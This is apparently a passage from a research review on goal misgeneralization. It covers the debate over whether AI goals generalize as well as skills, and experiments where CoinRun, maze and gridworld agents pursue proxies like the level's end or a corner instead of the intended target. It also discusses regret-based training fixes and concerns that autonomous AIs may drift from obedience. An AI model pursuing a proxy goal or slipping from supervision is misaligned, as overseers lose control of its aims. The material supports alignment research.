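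But a model can understand human values without being motivated by them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* grants that AIs will mostly not be confused about what their supervisors want, but predicts that training will give them slightly different desires. A pretrained model has concepts of both honesty and what raters like to hear, and fine-tuning could train it to act on either. Millidge calls it trivial to make an agent plan for a chosen goal if it plans with an explicit model of the world, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an agent that also acts on learned habits.

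One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that pretraining might still help, because concepts apply across many more situations than particular sights and sounds do, so goals made of concepts should generalize further. Evolution had to specify human drives in simple sensory terms because genes hold so little information, but educated adults often have goals, such as justice, that they can apply to situations their ancestors never faced. Developers could therefore try to build an AI's goals from concepts it has already learned, though they couldn't do this with a CoinRun agent that has no concept of a coin.

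In other respects, goals are easier to teach in games than in the real world. Touching a coin is a much simpler goal than promoting human welfare, and a program can calculate the reward exactly, without human preference data. If an agent still learns the wrong goal in a game, the cause must be ambiguity in the training levels and the network's inductive biases, rather than the complexity of human values or the cost of preference data.

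Kumar's list also includes the hope that better AIs will help people supervise other AIs. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Supervisors can also inspect an AI's internals and test it in simulations. One critic replied that debate still depends on a trustworthy judge, and that people's stated preferences often conflict with what they later wish they had chosen. Another participant answered that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably object to being killed. That seems right if they understand a plan's consequences, but those are hard to understand when a capable AI proposes the plan. In a game with an automatic reward, only the inspection and testing still apply.

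### Has the agent learned the intended goal?

Optimists such as Millidge have a strong case if the agent already has the right goal. As Byrnes describes the dispute, they say that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can apply it in a very wide range of situations. Pessimists doubt that the motivation is robust, because an agent may have been helpful so far because it was pursuing a proxy goal.

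Good performance in training can't show whether an agent's goals will transfer as far as its skills, because many goals may fit the same training. Networks that perform equally well can also compute their answers in essentially different ways. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing can't provide adequate assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the related point that a model must behave well for the right reasons if people are to trust it in situations they can't check.

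In a game, researchers can often check whether an agent intended an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether the agent would have behaved differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent fails this test for the coin. It runs to the end of the level even if it is certain to get the coin without doing so. An agent trained with coins in many different places passes, because it stops heading for the end when a coin is right in front of it.

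An agent that has learned to go for coins can keep that goal in situations it wasn't trained on. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20%, and it then went for coins anywhere in the level. This is good evidence for the optimists, because the agent had no training with coins in the other 80%. It also supports the pessimists' point that the agent must learn the right goal first, because when the coin was always at the very end in training, the agent usually ignored coins placed in the middle. Both tests used CoinRun levels, so they don't show whether the goal would persist after a bigger change.

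### Byrnes on autonomy and supervision

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine AIs learning in different ways. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, also improved without human examples, but it used a built-in simulator to determine who had won. Mathematicians often have to rely on their own sense of which ideas make sense together, and this judgment improves with practice.

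An AI that could do all three things in any field would keep inventing new technology and new ways of thinking, and so create its own distribution shifts. Byrnes expects its capabilities to survive them, since the world would keep correcting its beliefs but not its goals. If people supervised it closely, however, they could consider each discovery and tell the AI what they thought of it. The optimists' argument works much better then, because the AI never gets far beyond situations its supervisors have thought about.

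Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI, so he offers a closer one. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Like a programmer choosing a reward function, she gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of that time, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns, she finds that they have invented ice cream, video games and contraception. The humans never shared her aim, and this mattered more once they could change their surroundings.

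Optimists can reply that developers needn't leave their AIs alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers three versions of this reply:

1. People will stay involved at nearly every step. He agrees that this is how people use current language models, and in 2025 he thought that no publicly available model could do all three kinds of work to any significant degree. But he expects developers to build AIs that can, and these AIs won't need people to fill the gaps.
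2. An AI could learn autonomously and remain obedient, using its abilities only on the problems people give it. Byrnes regards this as an open question. The AI might also use them to find strange new ways of satisfying its own drives, and he thinks the answer depends on how developers build it.
3. Developers could give an AI an explicit goal, which Ev never managed to do with genetic fitness. He thinks this might work, but there is no historical precedent for a fixed goal surviving repeated changes in how its owner understands the world.

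He is mostly pessimistic. He doesn't think the transition has to be sudden, and thinks it will probably take longer than a single training run. But he suspects that people will waste the extra time, and that competition will favor AIs less inclined to obey because those AIs will make more money. He also thinks obedient AIs wouldn't be enough for a good future, since people might use them unwisely, though that is a separate question from whether goals generalize.

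His claim that good motivations are unlikely to survive autonomous learning is the weakest part of his case, as he partly acknowledges. One commenter points out that modern humans still avoid pain and injury, even when they face dangers Ev never planned for, such as car crashes. The commenter thinks an aversion to killing people would similarly survive a great deal of learning if developers reinforced it strongly enough. The human example shows that some drives last, but not that developers can choose which ones.

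Most game experiments test agents with frozen weights, so they can't show whether further learning would bring an agent's goal closer to the intended one. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any information about reward there. ACE got the coin in 65.42% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of these successes may not reflect any effort to get the coin. ACE scored about 10 percentage points above that baseline, and the standard agent fewer than 4. The improvement is modest, but it shows that an agent trained from scratch can move toward the intended goal without further reward. However, ACE's designers built it to extend concepts to new situations, so the result isn't evidence that agents do this without being designed to.

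### Where the two sides expect different results

Both sides can accept that an agent will sometimes learn a proxy if nothing in training distinguishes it from the intended goal. They should disagree about what happens after training has ruled out one proxy. Suppose an agent has been trained with coins in enough different places that it no longer just runs to the end of the level, but every coin was yellow. If Millidge is right that goals transfer easily to new situations, the agent should go for a blue coin as long as it can recognize the object as a coin. Someone who agrees with Soares would be less surprised if the agent ignored the blue coin and went for a yellow gem.

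The two views also have different implications for the effect of skill. Millidge's view implies that, among agents that stay competent in new levels, more capable ones should choose the intended target at least as often as less capable ones, because their judgment will have improved along with their skill. On the opposite view, the share of competent runs in which the agent chooses the intended target could stay flat or fall while the number of competent runs rises.

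A third test would compare an agent trained from scratch with one built on a pretrained language model, using the same game and ambiguous reward. Optimists should expect the pretrained agent to choose the intended goal much more often, and to hesitate or ask for help before it makes a mistake. Pessimists can expect it to explain the intended goal well and still pursue the proxy, so the researchers would have to record its actions as well as its explanations.

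The sharpest disagreement is about agents that keep learning without supervision. If an agent starts with the intended goal and its designers then stop rewarding it, optimists should expect it to keep that goal as it discovers new things to do. Pessimists expect the goal to drift, or small flaws in it to matter more as the agent's options multiply. Byrnes warns that we can't settle this by observing language models that don't yet learn in such an open-ended way. Researchers could run a small-scale test with a game agent if the game lets it keep discovering new options and they measure its goal as often as its skill.

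## What happens in procedurally generated games when the goal and its proxy come apart?

CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level, began as a test of skill. Researchers often tested game-playing agents on the same levels used for training, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) objected in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this reveals little about how an agent copes with anything new. CoinRun generates its levels, so they could train an agent on a fixed number of them and test it on others. Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin to test agents' goals.

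### How many levels a skill requires

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited number. Every agent received the same total amount of training and was then tested over 10,000 episodes without training further. They ran the experiment with both a small network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels solved | Small network, new levels solved | Deeper network, training levels solved | Deeper network, new levels solved |
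|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones from the same generator. The deeper network nearly closed this gap with 4,000 training levels, while the small one needed 16,000. The agent needed even more levels for the mazes, where it saw only the cells around it and had to remember the rest. It solved 87% of new mazes after training on 16,000 and needed about 64,000 to reach 98%.

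Even a score of two thirds overstates the weakest agents' skill. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes versions of CoinRun and the maze. To measure what an agent could score trivially, they trained a policy that couldn't see the screen. It averaged 5 points out of 10 in CoinRun, so it got the coin in half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. Procgen's CoinRun differs from the version the weakest agents played, so the comparison is rough, but an agent that solves 67% of new levels may not have learned much more than to run right and jump.

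Across the Procgen games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

An agent trained on few levels plays new ones badly, so there is no competent behavior from which to infer a goal. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. But even the high CoinRun scores don't show which goal an agent learned, because the coin was at the far right in the test levels too. An agent that went for coins and an agent that simply ran right would both have scored 98%.

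### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed gaps well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training.

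An agent can hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agent would get the coin if the coin were invisible. The agent got the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins. Shah and colleagues made the same comparison in a replication and found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. The standard agent in *CoinRun* also did only slightly better than its invisible-coin baseline, so any attraction was weak.

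The replication by Shah and colleagues is strong evidence because they changed nearly everything except the position of the coin. They used a different training algorithm, a network with memory, ten seeds, and almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. The extra levels made no difference to the goal the agent learned, because the coin was at the end of all of them. In the original CoinRun experiments, training on more levels from the same generator greatly improved skill, but an agent can't learn to prefer the coin to the end of the level unless the two are in different places in some training levels.

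Including a few training levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy can be enough to make agents much less likely to pursue the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying shares of the training levels. When the share was just 2%, the agents were far less likely to run past the coin at test, and larger shares reduced the problem further. If the training set had the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000, and in some of these the coin would have been on the agent's route anyway. Later experiments in other games, including some by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, measured how large this share has to be.

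The 2% result is encouraging for designers who know to vary the coin's position, but less useful to those who haven't noticed that the coin is always on the right. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating every kind of variation that will matter. The result also doesn't show how quickly a coin-ignoring agent would learn to go for coins, since these agents saw randomly placed coins throughout training. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether brief retraining would be enough to teach an agent to do this.

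The measurements also have a smaller gap. Langosco and colleagues counted missed coins in the changed levels, but they counted deaths and stuck agents only in levels like those used in training. They inferred from watching the agent, rather than from a count of these failures, that its skill survived the shift. The inference is reasonable because moving the coin doesn't move the obstacles.

### What the agent's value function had learned

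PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, trains a value function alongside the policy and uses its estimates to determine which actions to reinforce. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

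The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value function gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had followed these estimates, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 runs where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, the value function had learned to favor the wall, and neither had learned to favor the coin.

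Langosco and colleagues infer that a policy could learn a wrong goal even from a correct value function. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because the value function in their experiment was also wrong. That error is some evidence against Millidge's view that judging outcomes generalizes better than producing them, although this value function was trained only on levels where the coin was beside the wall.

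### The corner and the cheese

In the first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on generated mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

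In CoinRun, by contrast, 2% was enough, probably because the penalty for following the proxy is larger there. If the cheese is a few squares from the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner will often find it a few steps late. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a five-step delay reduces the discounted reward by only 0.5%, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level loses the entire reward.

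*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these mice, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice in 82% of mazes: the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Seeing cheese nearby made the mouse more likely to go for it. "Go to the corner" is therefore too simple a description of this agent's goal, which seems to depend on the situation. The 71% doesn't contradict the original result, because the mouse that ignored the cheese had trained with it in a single corner.

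Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image) at one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they changed a single number in one of these grids, the mouse often headed for the corresponding place in the maze instead. So the network had information about where the cheese was, even though the mouse often went somewhere else.

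Under the stricter definition, a case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could easily have pursued the intended goal. The mouse probably qualifies, because it already tracks the cheese and often goes to it. The CoinRun agent is a less clear case, because if it doesn't represent the coin at all, as Trinh and colleagues suspected, it lacks a skill it would need to pursue the coin.

### Yellow things and lines

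In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so position played no part. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. They call this goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the mouse to seek lines. But the training reward fits seeking yellow things as well as it fits seeking lines, so the experiment is better evidence that training leaves the goal undetermined than that the mouse learned the wrong one.

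Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the game image for the mouse in the original setup made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. Some of the preference for gems could therefore have come from not seeing the line. They built a simpler maze with redrawn objects, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each on 1,000 levels. Most still strongly preferred the gem, so the original finding held.

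Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this result to how screen images encode color. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel will treat a green line as its target and may overlook a red one. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split about evenly. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for just over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

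Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately, by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps and a random one about 96. Most agents stayed skilled when they met the green line and the gem, but they differed in which one they pursued. The same training procedure thus produced equally competent agents with different goals, as we would expect if many goals fit the same training. A finding about one or a few trained agents may therefore not hold for another.

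### Keys and shields that are no longer needed

In Langosco and colleagues' fourth experiment, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only chests earn a reward, but keys help the agent open them, whereas a corner helps an agent get cheese only by coincidence. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

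The agent routinely took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues don't say how often the agent did this, but they report that its average return was much lower than in training. The detours alone probably can't explain the drop, since opening a chest 40 steps late reduces its discounted value by only about 4%. Chasing the inventory would reduce the return much more, and the test levels may also have had fewer chests to open.

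Shah and colleagues found something similar in a 14 × 14 gridworld that starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points themselves. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

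In one experiment, agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, and all were tested on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but after that a trained agent has often destroyed them all. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps had sometimes been without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

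The agents trained on short episodes had learned a partly correct goal, since they did collect some apples after the monsters were gone. Their behavior fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. They had also seen evidence of the difference in training, where apples earned them points and shields never did. The agents caused the shift themselves by destroying the monsters and continuing to play, without anyone having to move an object.

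In another of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent's own learning causes the shift. The agent, which never stops learning, earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Continued reward did correct its behavior, as the fictional Hebbar would have predicted. But when Shah and colleagues made it impossible for trees to grow back once the last one was gone, the agent destroyed the forest permanently and could earn no more reward to correct its behavior. The agent may have had a wrong goal, or it may just not have learned yet that sparse forests grow back slowly. The slow recovery could support the second reading, although an agent with no trees also has little to learn from.

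### The choice of test shifts

These experiments show that an agent can keep its skills and lose the intended goal. Other researchers have reproduced the CoinRun result and the preference for the yellow gem, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar games. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether goals usually fail before skills do. Langosco and colleagues changed only what separated the goal from its proxy, and kept the controls, obstacles and rules the same. Shah and colleagues required each of their main examples to show bad behavior, visibly intact skills and a recognizable goal, which excluded experiments in which the agent lost its skills.

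A shift of the other kind is easy to produce. Shah and colleagues turned the 3D view of a partner-following agent (discussed in a later section) upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It had lost its skill, and its behavior no longer gave any sign of its goal. A shift that damages skill without destroying it would be more informative. Suppose a mouse that has trained with cheese in different places around the maze is put on a slippery floor, where half its moves go in a random direction. It might run out of time in most mazes, but if it nearly always ended up at the cheese when it reached a destination, its goal would have survived better than its skill.

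In some existing results, agents may have kept their goal after losing most of their skill. Cobbe and colleagues made a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over platforms, so running right is not a good proxy for collecting them. Agents trained on 100 of these levels averaged 14.0 points on them but only 2.2 on new ones. Each coin is worth 1 point, with 9 more for collecting them all, so these agents probably got about two coins per new level. They may still have been looking for coins, but to find out we would need to compare them with agents that couldn't see the coins, and Cobbe and colleagues were interested only in the score.

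The choice of which features to vary can reverse the conclusion about whether goals or capabilities generalize further. In a hypothetical game, 20 features never change in training, such as the coin's position and color, the strength of gravity and the speed of the enemies. A researcher changes them one at a time. Three changes make the agent pursue a wrong goal, nine make it die or get stuck, and eight have no effect. If the researcher publishes only the first three, goals will look more fragile than capabilities, although capabilities failed three times as often. In 2022, Shah and colleagues asked for a real estimate of the fraction of fixed training features that lead to goal misgeneralization when someone varies them.

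Two later projects come closer to that than the original experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects in different colors and shapes, and recorded skill and preference for each, though always in the same small maze. Brown and Young evaluated agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, to predict how goals generalize rather than to demonstrate a failure. This sample is much broader, but it still includes only variations the researchers thought of, and neither project covers everything that stayed constant in training.

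The original experiments tell us even less about whether the gap grows with capability. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks were considerably better at new Procgen levels, but they didn't separate the rewarded objects from their proxies, so we don't know whether larger networks would also have been better at pursuing the objects rather than the proxies. Someone could repeat the comparison with the coin moved and count how often each network went for the coin in the episodes where it stayed alive.

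## How many levels that separate the goal from its proxy must training contain?

In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents much less likely to run past it. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in three other games, to find out how rare such levels can be before an agent learns the proxy. They also tested whether a training method that searches for these levels works with fewer of them.

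### A formal definition of distinguishing levels

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy, each written as a reward function, and let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under R. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ in it is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R:

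V^R(π; θ) < max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − C

The definition is one-sided because training rewards only R. It considers only whether an agent can lose some of that reward by following the proxy, and one policy that does so is enough for a level to count as distinguishing. If walls seal off the corner of a maze, for example, every policy is equally bad at reaching the corner, including one that avoids the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse that tries to reach the corner might find the cheese anyway.

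A share α of training levels is C-distinguishing. After the distribution shift, this share rises to β. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Average reward can hide a wrong goal

Standard training aims for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels, an objective known as maximum expected value. Training never reaches it exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within some small ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, it shows that there is a policy π with all of these properties:

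- V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε
- π is optimal for R̃ under Λ_deploy
- V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

Here Λ_train and Λ_deploy are the distributions of levels before and after the shift. If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can perform almost perfectly in training and then pursue the proxy perfectly at the expense of the intended goal. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. Its loss is zero in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α.

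Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and there are three mice. The first always goes to the corner, the second always gets the cheese, and the third goes for the cheese but fails at random in 2% of its attempts in any maze. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and assume that the first mouse never reaches the cheese by accident when the cheese is elsewhere.

| Invented results, α = 1% | Average return in training | Average return if every maze is distinguishing | Worst-case regret |
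|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Always gets the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes for the cheese, fails 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The corner-runner scores higher in training than the slightly clumsy mouse with the right goal, so a designer who chose between them by average return would choose the one with the wrong goal.

Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization can happen when α ≤ ε, not that it must. The mouse that always gets the cheese is also within ε of the best average, and the theorem leaves out the inductive biases that determine which mouse training produces. An α above ε doesn't guarantee a safe agent either. If ε is 0.005 in the example, the mouse that always runs to the corner is no longer within ε of the best average, but a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes still is. If α is 0, then α ≤ ε even when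 ε is 0, so even perfect training on the training levels doesn't rule out the proxy. Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 describes much the same situation.

### Choosing levels by regret

The last column of the table separates the mice much more clearly. The regret of a policy in a level is the return it misses there:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Under the minimax expected regret objective, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected regret on its own worst distribution of levels. In practice, a second program, called the adversary, selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. Against a corner-runner, it selects distinguishing mazes, where the cheese is not in the corner and regret is 1, and drops ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in the corner and regret is 0. If this raises the share of distinguishing mazes from 1% to 50%, the corner-runner's average return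 in training falls from 0.99 to 0.50, and going to the corner is no longer close to optimal.

Theorem 2 covers policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. For any such policy,

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

This holds for any α and any proxy, as long as the adversary can choose any level that might occur after the shift. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε therefore falls at most ε short of the optimal return under any distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every distribution of levels has worst-case regret of at most ε.

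The methods are less unequal than the two theorems suggest, because ε measures a different thing in each. Getting within 0.01 of the best average return is much easier than getting within 0.01 of the best return in every level. A policy that does the latter must also have kept its skills in every level, so Theorem 2 rules out every kind of failure, not only wrong goals. It describes the agent that successful training would produce, and experiments have to show how close real training gets.

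An adversary that simply selected levels with low reward would not work as well. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the adversary found mazes in which walls blocked every route to the cheese. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mice did not learn to do well in either kind of maze. An adversary that measures regret correctly leaves out unsolvable mazes, because no policy could do better in them and their regret is therefore zero.

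### How PLR and ACCEL select levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). In some rounds it generates new levels at random, runs the agent in them, estimates its regret and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In other rounds it takes levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) that trains the agent only on stored levels. Training on the new random levels as well would pull the agent toward good average performance and away from a small worst-case regret.

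PLR can only reuse levels that the random generator happens to produce. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high. This assumes that similar levels have similar regret. That is reasonable for an agent that runs to the corner in a maze with the cheese in the middle, because moving a wall usually won't make it go for the cheese. ACCEL can therefore generate many such mazes from one.

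### The thresholds in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in 13 × 13 mazes, modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues, and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. They compared PLR and ACCEL with domain randomization, the standard method, which samples training levels from a fixed distribution. They then tested every trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

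| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained by random sampling did worse in distinguishing levels but still did well in ordinary ones. To check whether the cause was a wrong goal, the researchers also scored each agent on the proxy. As returns on the intended goal fell, agents visited the corner or the dish more often and carried more keys, so they still had enough skill to pursue a goal.

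These percentages correspond to many levels. Training in the corner game lasted 200 million steps, with 256 copies running in parallel for 128 steps per round. If each copy received one new maze per round, an agent trained by random sampling saw roughly 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of these, about 16,000, had the cheese placed at random, the agents still learned to favor the corner. The CoinRun agents needed only about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. The number of distinguishing levels therefore matters less than how much reward the agent loses, on average, by following the proxy.

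The regret-based methods usually needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret worked best, largely preventing goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested. At the smallest share, the random generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes in an entire training run in the corner game, and ACCEL made the rest by copying and editing them.

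The comparison is somewhat unfair to random sampling. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, but PLR and ACCEL also ran the agent in many levels just to estimate its regret, and in the corner and dish games they took about twice as long. A separate experiment with the dish game suggests that this extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference. With longer training, random sampling gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1%, but at smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps of random sampling did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

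The thresholds also depend on how easily the network can learn the proxy. The agents received the maze as a stack of grids, with six identical grids showing the dish's position and only one showing the cheese's. The researchers repeated the dish grid to make agents more likely to pursue the dish. When they used a single grid for each, all the methods, including random sampling, were somewhat robust even at small shares. Theorem 1 applied equally to both versions, and the difference came from the inductive biases. A share of 1% or 10% is therefore not necessarily safe in another game.

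The researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in 122 different places in the same maze. With more advanced training methods and larger shares of levels that separate the goal from its proxy, agents reliably reached the cheese in more of these places. But some agents that usually went for the cheese still missed it in particular spots. High average performance can hide these failures in new mazes, as it can hide a wrong goal in training.

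### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this for a small maze by finding the shortest path to the cheese. For keys and chests, their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting things. Designers won't have such a program for most real tasks, so practical methods estimate regret. In these experiments, the researchers estimated it as the agent's highest return so far in the level minus its current average return there.

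With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best past return underestimated what was possible. Levels that it always played badly therefore looked as if they could not be played better. Editing levels made ACCEL's results worse, apparently because it followed the biased estimates further than PLR did. The estimate is thus least reliable for an agent that pursues the proxy so consistently that it never reaches the intended goal by chance.

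Estimates of regret can also fail when the only issue is skill. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined two common estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. They grouped 2,500 levels by how often an agent solved them. One estimate was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn from a level and rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other was so noisy that it often favored levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect the agent's value function, which made poor predictions when the robot could see little of its surroundings. The estimate in the maze experiments doesn't use a value function, so its failure in keys and chests must have another cause.

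Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate. This score peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, and training on high-scoring levels beat the regret-based methods in four sets of tasks. XLand, discussed later, also favors tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. This rule may be less suitable for correcting a wrong goal. If a corner-runner gets the cheese by accident in 2% of distinguishing mazes, those mazes score 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, when the maximum is 0.25. The agent's regret in the same mazes is 0.98. Training with this rule could therefore skip the levels that would correct the agent, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody has tested it for this purpose.

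### Rare levels need a correct reward and a generator that can produce them

Both theorems assume that the reward is correct even in unusual levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where a program detects whether the mouse has reached the cheese. When people judge the results, they are most likely to make mistakes in unusual situations. A regret-based adversary could then do harm by selecting situations in which the faulty reward is high for behavior nobody wants and training the agent on them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels, but they don't offer such a method.

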